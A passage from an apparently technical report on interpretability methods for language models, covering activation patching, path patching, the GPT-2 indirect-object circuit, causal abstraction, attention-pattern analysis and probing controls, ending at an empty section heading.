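Ablation is simpler than patching because it doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and later layers may rely on the component's usual output. An average keeps what stays constant across the texts and removes what varies. Both methods disrupt everything the component contributes on a given prompt, so they can show that it matters but not which concept it carries. Ablation also tends to push activations further from those the model normally produces, which can make the results unreliable.

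Both ablation and ordinary patching affect everything later in the model. If patching head A changes the answer, A may contribute to the output directly, or it may act through a later head, B. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to tell these cases apart. To measure the connection from A to B:

1. Save the activations from the clean and corrupted prompts.
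2. Run the clean prompt with A's corrupted output, but hold all the other heads at their saved clean outputs. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the input that B would receive.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, giving B the recorded input and letting everything after B respond normally.

If the answer changes, the connection affects it. Researchers can narrow the test by altering only the part of B's input that determines where B attends, or only the part that determines what it copies.

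### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues developed path patching for what was then, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule gives the answer: take the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

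Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model, probably because "Mary" then has to be more likely than every other token, not just "John".

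For the corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice. They then worked backwards from the output. Path patching at the last token identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) that directly and strongly raised the score of the right answer. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and the researchers called them name movers. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Path patching also identified two heads that consistently lowered the score of the right answer.

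To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary", Wang and colleagues patched connections into the part of the name movers' input that determines where they attend. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence this attention. When they patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads depend on other heads that act at the second "John". Some of these attend to the first "John", and others to the token just after it. The model therefore roughly follows the simple rule. It detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name.

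Wang and colleagues also wanted to know what information the four middle heads pass on. It could be the repeated name itself ("avoid John") or the place where that name first occurred ("avoid the fourth word"). They took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into runs on the originals. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name, but its first "John" stands where "Mary" stands in the original. Other alterations changed the name, or both the name and the position. The table shows the resulting logit differences between "Mary" and "John":

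| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model rate "John" as more likely than "Mary". Reversing both favored "John" almost as strongly as the model had originally favored "Mary". Wang and colleagues approximate the six results by 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. The model has computed something like a pointer to an earlier place in the sentence, a concept few people would have thought to look for.

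When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. This behaviour resembles an OR circuit, so removing a component can make it look far less important than it normally is. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, bringing the total to 26.

To test the whole explanation, the researchers replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. However, a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came even closer to the full model, so a high score on this test does not show that an explanation is complete. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst cases found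 sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The circuit must therefore omit something the model can use. It also includes only attention heads, although the model could not do the task when the researchers removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model detects the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

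### What a search would have found

If a researcher had instead taken the activation at the final "to" in a late layer and searched for its nearest neighbours, the matches would probably have included passages about one person giving something to another, and passages where the next word is a name, perhaps "Mary". The researcher could have correctly concluded from these matches that the model was about to write "Mary", without designing any corrupted prompts.

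The matches would not have explained why. The model could have reached the same activation by copying the first name in the sentence, which is also "Mary". Changing the order of the names would expose that simpler rule, but that is itself an intervention, on the text instead of the activations. The matches would also not have revealed the two heads that lower the score of "Mary", because the final activation contains only the sum of all contributions. The position information would have been hard to recognise too, because HARP's agent looks for a theme in the matching texts, and texts in which a word occurs twice at a certain distance may not share one.

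### Testing a complete hypothesis

Patching can show that an activation affects the output without showing exactly what it represents. Geiger and colleagues therefore compare the result of each patch with a prediction. They write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, match its variables to places in the network, and swap values between runs. They call this an interchange intervention. In their 2021 paper, they imagine a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and ask whether it first computes x + y at a certain place. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If that place holds x + y, replacing its contents with those from a run on (4, 5, 6) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds only x, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

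Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, which makes the algorithm a "causal abstraction" of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that patching, path patching, ablation and steering all fit within this framework. They point out that researchers already know every low-level cause of a network's output, since they can inspect every number and operation. Researchers lack a simpler account that people can understand and that still predicts what interventions will do.

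One difficulty is finding the right thing to swap. A variable may correspond to a direction that runs across many of an activation's numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false) into two internal numbers:

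h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and 0.60 for (0, 1), so both answers are right. Suppose we think that h₁ represents the first input. Then replacing h₁ in the run on (0, 1) with its value from the run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, should make both inputs count as true. But the sum is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The hypothesis about the algorithm was right, but h₁ alone doesn't represent the first input, because the network rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate (h₁, h₂) back, swap the first coordinate, and restore the rotation, the network answers "true".

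Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation, swaps the chosen coordinates between runs, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors and repeats, keeping the network fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed space, where some dimensions carry the variables and the rest carry everything else. The original method required a manual search for the number of dimensions each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, learned this number during training instead.

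Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. They found places in the network that matched these intermediate steps with 100% accuracy. They also got 100% on a language model that judges whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the part they had found in that model into separate representations of the two words, so the model had stored both words without yet working out the relation between them. A perfect score therefore shows that swapping has the predicted effects, but a researcher may need further tests to tell whether the model has computed a concept or only stored what it needs to compute it.

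### Directions in robot models

A recent case shows that a small change in activations can have a large effect. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed only the instruction. Some changes replaced a word with a synonym or a more general term. Others reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right", named an object that was not there, or removed the instruction. They then patched activations in the part of each model that generates movements. Their metric was based on how closely the model's output matched the original demonstration.

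Both models responded relatively little to more general wording or to mentions of objects that were not in the scene, but strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions. Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much the overall arrangement of the activations changed. In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions had some of the largest effects on the output but changed this arrangement comparatively little. They suggest that phrases for directions lie close together in the model's internal space, so a small shift there can make a large difference to the movement.

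If that is right, a similarity search could easily treat "the left plate" and "the right plate" as close matches and miss the distinction that matters most for controlling the robot. The evidence is indirect, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared whole sets of activations and did not search for nearest neighbours. They did not clearly observe the same pattern in π0.5. In GR00T N1.7, they estimated the effects with attribution patching, a faster approximation that agreed closely with ordinary patching in that model. Their metric can show that the change in wording affected the movement, but not whether either model understood the reversed instruction.

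## The case for reading attention patterns

HARP also lacks an attention-pattern probe. An activation contains the information that has reached a token by a given layer, with no record of where it came from. Attention weights show which positions each head drew on. The model computes them every time it processes a text, so researchers can collect them without training anything, writing a second prompt or changing the model.

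### How a head computes its weights

A head multiplies each activation x by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. An earlier position i gets a score, which is the dot product of the query at the current position t and the key at i. Leaving out a constant scaling factor:

score(t, i) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_i)

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

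a(t, i) = exp(score(t, i)) / Σⱼ exp(score(t, j))

Here j runs over position t and every position before it. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, converts the sum into a vector that the model adds to the residual stream:

output(t) = W_O × Σᵢ a(t, i) W_V xᵢ

The attention weight on a token depends on the scores of all the tokens the head can attend to. Suppose a head can attend to only three tokens, "apple", "pear" and "box", with scores of 3, 1 and 0 (invented figures). The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the text contained a fourth token with a score of 4, the weight on "apple" would fall to 0.26, even though its score would still be 3.

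Elhage and colleagues divide this computation into two parts. The query-key part (W_Q and W_K) determines where the head attends, and the output-value part (W_V and W_O) determines what it copies from there. Once the weight on a token is fixed, the token's contribution depends only on that token and not on the position that receives it.

The split can explain some strange errors that Elhage and colleagues often found in very small models with a single layer and no MLPs. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep it in mind". The same head might attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay". Because it copies the same thing from "keep" in both cases, it must also make "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind" more likely.

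### Scoring a pattern that someone expects

The simplest attention-pattern probe measures how closely a head follows a pattern chosen in advance. The best-known such pattern is that of the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and makes the model more likely to repeat it. In general, it completes [A][B] … [A] with [B]. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls the two parts of this behaviour prefix matching and copying.

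*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Ordinary text would be a weaker test, because a head that attends to any plausible next word would often attend to the right one by chance. In the sequence "fork cloud nine lamp fork cloud nine lamp", an induction head should attend to the first "cloud" at the second "fork", to the first "nine" at the second "cloud", and so on. A simple score is the average attention weight on the expected token. If a head gives the four expected tokens weights of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, it scores 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.16, since it can attend to between five and eight positions at each step.

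This score measures only prefix matching. To test for copying, we would also need to check whether the head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

A high score also doesn't explain how the head finds the right place. In the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next. The activation at "Sally" therefore records that the previous token was "Aunt", and the query at the second "Aunt" matches it. The earlier head's pattern, read by itself, shows only that the head attends to the previous token, so a reader would have no reason to connect it with repeating names.

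Olsson and colleagues made a much larger claim about induction heads, that they account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 models through training. In a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and this ability improved sharply. When they altered the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads formed, the improvement shifted too. They also removed individual heads in more than 50,000 experiments. Even so, they rate the evidence as strong and causal only for small models without MLPs. For large models, they call the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability correlational, and say that other factors could explain it.

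Researchers can build a similar score for more complex strategies. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained a small model with one attention head per layer on a graph in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model received the last node of one branch and had to name that branch's first node. One way to solve this is to trace the path backwards from the end. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how much of the model's attention to the graph's edges fell on the correct branch.

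If a model spread its attention evenly over k branches, the correct branch would get 1/k of it. On longer paths that the model failed to learn, the correct branch's share was 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, almost exactly 1/k. On the tasks with three or more branches that the model learned, the share was substantially higher, and the attention moved backwards along the path from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the successful models seem to work backwards.

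With two branches, however, the share stayed near one half even when the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model followed one branch forwards and, if that didn't lead to the target, chose the other by elimination. If so, the score was low because it was not designed to detect this strategy. A low score is evidence against one hypothesis, but the model may still be attending in a systematic way.

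### Finding patterns without a hypothesis

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried to find recurring patterns without specifying them in advance. They worked with StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The largest has 1,920 attention heads. For a text of 256 tokens, each head's pattern is a grid of 256 by 256 weights. The researchers treated these grids as black-and-white images, hid half of each and trained a vision model to fill in the missing half. Training used 72 million patterns but less than 100 hours of GPU time.

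Attention patterns are easier to use across models than activations are. Activations from two models can have different numbers of dimensions, and the dimensions need not correspond, so a store of activations from one model is of little direct use for searching another. Attention grids have the same size and meaning in every model if the texts are the same length. A vision model trained on patterns from the smallest StarCoder2 model reconstructed the middle-sized model's patterns nearly as well as a vision model trained on the middle-sized model's patterns.

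Katzy and colleagues grouped each head's patterns by similarity. Some groups had the diagonal lines typical of induction heads, and others had vertical stripes, which appear when a head attends to the same few tokens from many positions. They also found nested squares that, as far as they know, nobody had described before. The squares disappeared when the models processed random tokens instead of code, so they may be a sign that a head is doing something useful with the text. But the method identifies only a pattern's shape, and someone still has to work out what the head does.

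They then used the groups to predict whether the model's next completion would be correct. Their classifier received only the group to which each head's pattern belonged, without any text, activations or answers. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, depending on the task. It did best at judging whether the model had ended a line correctly. For variable names, text strings and true-or-false values, it was right only 55% to 60% of the time, which is too unreliable for checking individual completions. Katzy and colleagues cite other work that uses attention patterns to detect and reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model.

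To check whether the heads the classifier found most informative affect the model's answers, they set the output of those heads to zero. They tested this on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. On the line-ending task, removing a small number of heads from the largest model produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, or 13.6% of the 2,000. Removing too many made every correct answer wrong, whereas removing heads at random caused a more gradual decline.

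This result is harder to interpret than it first appears. Accuracy improved when Katzy and colleagues removed a few of the heads whose patterns predicted mistakes, as we would expect if those heads caused the mistakes, but it also improved when they removed a few of the heads whose patterns predicted success. They suspect that several groups of heads compete to produce the answer and that removing some of them settles the competition, though they say this needs more research. In any case, the classifier's weights did not show whether a head helped or hindered the model. The size of the gain also depends on the test set being balanced, because a model that is usually right in ordinary use has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to lose.

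### Explaining why a head attends

Reading an attention pattern doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* when they traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their earlier method showed that features at the first "Sally" contributed strongly to the answer, "Sally". This means only that the model wrote "Sally" because its heads attended to "Sally", which explains very little.

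Their solution uses the fact that a score multiplies one activation by another. If an SAE describes each activation as a sum of features, multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features. In an invented example, the activation at the second "Aunt" has a feature for aunts with strength 2. The activation at "Sally" has a feature for names with strength 1.5 and one for names of aunts or uncles with strength 1. If the head's matrices multiply the first pair by 0.2 and the second by 1.2, then the score is:

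2 × 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0

Another name in the text with only the general name feature would score 0.6. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so "Sally" would get e^2.4 ≈ 11 times as much attention.

The heads that Kamath and colleagues examined combined these two criteria, responding to names in general and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. To check this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only from the part of the computation that determines attention, leaving the information available for copying unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead.

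They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated for the change, much as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

The method also found heads that help the model produce opposites. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", the model answers "grand". Features at the end of the prompt that represent the idea of opposites affect how much certain heads attend to the French word for "small". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, the model began to offer other words for "small", such as "faible".

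In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, they found heads that attend to whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature. They tested this by suppressing the feature at the right option and adding it to a wrong one, and took the resulting changes in the model's choice as confirmation. They couldn't fully explain how the model determined which option was correct, because much of that computation lay in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't capture.

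Kamath and colleagues' study of a yes-or-no question gives the clearest example of something that attention can reveal and a single activation can't. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red". One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they don't. The first set signals that the property is plausible, and the second that something is wrong. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares that with the colour in the question. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

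The activation at "banana" must be identical in the two prompts because the colour comes later, so a search for similar activations would return the same matches for both. A search at a later token might well show that the model had classified one statement as plausible and the other as false. But it wouldn't show that the model did this by attending to the same word through different heads.

Explanations of this kind break down a head's attention scores, but its attention weights also depend on competition between positions, so a full account has to explain why the head didn't attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other positions but don't yet have an automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also label heads by their role on a particular prompt, and they expect many of those heads to do other things on other texts.

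Related methods look for the relevant parts of the activations in other ways. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's query-key space into components and reports how much of each attention score the components don't explain. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the small parts of activations through which one model component influences where another attends.

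### Rules about what is missing from a text

A researcher may want a description that holds across many texts instead of an explanation of one prompt. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive such descriptions from the same pairs of features. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when each output feature is active.

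The simplest rule is a skip-gram, in which one token followed later by another activates a feature. For example, one first-layer feature is active when a text contains "If" and later "then". Friedman and colleagues tested their rules on 100 features per head, using texts where each feature was highly active and texts where it was inactive. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well, but that the rules work less well in later layers.

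They also found absence rules. One feature is active towards the end of web addresses, when "://" precedes "com", unless the text contains "twitter". That word draws attention away from "://", just as the fourth token in the invented example reduced the weight on "apple". To test this effect, Friedman and colleagues added such words to the beginning of texts that already activated a feature. The feature became weaker as they added more copies.

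The paper is less clear about how common these rules are. It reports absence rules for over a quarter of features, and distracting words for over a third of skip-gram features in one place and a majority in another. The search considered only the strongest pair of features in each case, which the paper describes as a rough estimate.

Activation retrieval can miss absence rules because it relies on what the matching texts have in common. The top texts for the web-address feature would share web addresses, but nothing in them would indicate that "twitter" was missing. An SAE label based on top examples would miss the rule for the same reason. Query-key scores reveal it because they show which tokens would receive the most attention if they were present.

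Friedman and colleagues also isolated a few counting rules, such as a feature that is more active when "games" appears several times. Softmax gives a simple way to count, because the total attention on a word can rise with the number of times it occurs. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the first token of a text and to each "games", and almost no weight to anything else. One "games" then receives half the attention, three together receive three quarters, and nine receive 90%.

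### Why a large weight may mean little

Elhage and colleagues point to research that criticises treating attention weights as a measure of how much each token affects the output. Part of the problem is that the weights must add up to one, so a head has to assign all its attention even when no token is relevant. Induction heads, for instance, attend to the first token when there is no repetition to continue. Researchers call tokens that collect attention in this way attention sinks. Katzy and colleagues had to put their weights on a logarithmic scale because a few tokens received most of the attention, and their vision model otherwise failed to learn the patterns.

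What a head takes from a position depends on the length of the value vector as well as the weight. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "apple" a weight of 0.1. If the value vector at the first token has length 0.1 and the one at "apple" has length 5, the contributions have these lengths:

- first token: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- "apple": 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

"Apple" contributes more than five times as much, although the head gives it only a ninth of the attention. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the weights by the lengths of the value vectors when they display patterns. This makes sinks much less prominent, since their value vectors tend to be small. The product still measures only how much the head moves from each token. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use, or cancel another head's output. A sink may also be useful, as in the counting example,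 where the first token receives the attention that doesn't go to "games".

The objection is stronger when heads work together. Elhage and colleagues argue that attention patterns in models without MLPs are straightforward to interpret as long as each head acts alone. But an earlier head can change where a later one attends, as in induction, or what information the later head copies from there. Suppose one head copies information from "apple" to the label "A" with a weight of 0.8, and a head in a later layer copies from "A" to the last token with a weight of 0.5. The last token then receives information from "apple" with an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, though the later head's pattern shows no attention to "apple".

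We can find such routes by multiplying the patterns of the two heads, but the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs across different layers, not counting longer chains. In the small model that Elhage and colleagues studied, two-step copying had little effect on performance. They suspect it matters more in larger models.

Attention patterns also omit the work of the MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. This is a serious gap for the behaviour studied in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In Gemma3-27B, they found that certain features promote the answer "No" by default, and that other features suppress them when the activations have been disturbed. MLPs about 70% of the way through the model were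 necessary and sufficient for detection. MLPs process each position separately, so even a complete set of attention patterns would not show this step.

### Changing the pattern itself

Attention patterns are better at ruling out a direct route than at confirming one. If a head gives "pear" almost no weight, it took very little from that position, unless the value vector there was unusually long. If all the heads at the last token give "pear" almost no weight, any information about the pear probably reached the last token through some other token. Testing whether the answer depends on a position with a large weight requires an intervention.

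Removing a head, as Katzy and colleagues did, changes both where it attends and what it copies. To test the attention pattern alone, researchers can transfer only the attention weights from one run to another, as Vig and colleagues did with "he" and "she".

Kamath and colleagues intervened one step earlier, on the features that produce the pattern. In the question about the yellow banana, they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the queries of the heads that check whether the color fits the fruit. The heads that respond to a match then attended less to "banana", the heads that respond to a mismatch attended more to it, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The experiment links a concept to a change in attention and then to a change in the output, a link that neither the attention weights nor the answer could establish alone.

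They also found that amplifying the output of just one of these heads enough could reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the heads that detect a match took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the heads that detect a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model accepts a statement only if several heads each detect a match in some aspect of it, whereas one clear mismatch may be enough for the model to reject it.

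## Does a concept that can be read also drive behaviour?

Kamath and colleagues knew that the answer depended on the colour because it changed when they changed the colour features. Someone who only reads activations skips that step. The first disagreement between researchers who favour retrieval and those who favour intervention is over whether skipping it matters.

The argument for skipping causal intervention is that training adjusts a model only to improve its predictions, so it is unlikely to produce a computation that doesn't help with them. On this view, if we can read a concept from an activation, training must have produced the computation behind it, so the model uses the concept.

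The argument has some force, but a concept can be readable for other reasons. It may be a by-product of something else the model represents. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for nouns and verbs may succeed on activations that represent only the word's identity. The concept may also be left over from an earlier step, since what an early layer wrote to the residual stream can stay readable long after the last layer that used it. Or the probe may have learned to compute the concept from other information in the activations.

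### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested the last of these possibilities in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model than most in this report. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "cat", say, always had tag 17. The random tags carry no information about grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

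A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% while barely reducing its accuracy on the real ones.

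Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may score higher only because probes can identify individual words more easily from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind control tasks. It describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that activations can't contain the random tags, but each tag depends only on the word, which activations usually do contain. A high score on random tags therefore need not come from the probe alone.

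Researchers still use these controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will make the model answer correctly. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and the real probes beat it at all 50 layers and tasks in the main analysis.

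A control task tests the probe, though, and not the model. A perfectly selective probe would still show only that the information is there.

### Concepts that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a model represents only what its task requires. They trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They probed these models for tense, along with others trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

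The type of training made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.8% after past-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

One explanation is that the models began with word vectors from an earlier training run on other text, and these already contained information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense dropped to between 60% and 63%, so most of what the probe had read came from the earlier training. This matters for language models because they learn from text of every kind. A concept may be readable when a model processes a legal document because it was useful for predicting other text, such as recipes.

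Probes detected tense above chance even in the models with random starting vectors, whether or not tense varied in their training data. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built an artificial task that they fully controlled. Each example was a pair of strings of the letters a and b, and the model had to say whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a c into half the strings, chosen at random. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a model with spare capacity does not necessarily discard information that its task doesn't require. Today's language models are far larger than these, although they also have far more to represent.

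### Removing a concept and measuring the damage

These experiments show that a model can represent something its task does not require, but they don't show which readable concepts a given model uses. To investigate this, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deleted a concept from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

Deleting a concept usually takes more than one step. Suppose both the first and the third number in an activation are high for fruit. A probe may use only the first, and if we set that number to zero, a new probe can use the third. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, removed the direction or directions it used, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random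 directions.

| Concept | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction, intact | After removing random directions | After removing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

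A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information made it much worse. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part of speech back to the model and retrained its last step, performance recovered fully, so the deletion had probably not destroyed much else. The method worked less well for grammatical dependencies, which are not in the table. Removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was enough to cut accuracy to 12.3%.

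The finding about phrase boundaries seems to depend on the version of the test. In this one, BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. So BERT appears to make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word, but none when it can copy one. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier layer may have used the boundaries already, so whether a model uses a concept may depend on the layer as well as the task.

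They also report that, across their six concepts, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much damage removing the concept caused. Six concepts are too few to establish how often high probe accuracy misleads, but the phrase-boundary result shows that it can.

### Othello, where the two kinds of evidence agree

Sometimes reading and intervening support the same conclusion. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, the model mentioned earlier, which never saw a board and was trained only to predict legal next moves from lists of moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers read the board from the model's activations with a nonlinear probe, then edited the activations to represent a different board, for instance one with a single piece changed. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the model's predictions changed to fit the edited board.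 The original paper claims only that this works "in certain situations".

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler intervention. The researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", and could then control the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. Using labels that suited the model improved both the reading and the steering.

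The evidence probably agrees here because which moves are legal depends on the whole board, and the model had nothing else to learn. A large language model may represent phrase boundaries, or the sex of a user who asked for a recipe, but most of the words it predicts don't depend on them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. This adds to the evidence that models represent the board, but the evidence that a model uses the board to choose its moves still comes from interventions.

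### Readable from the start, but not a lever

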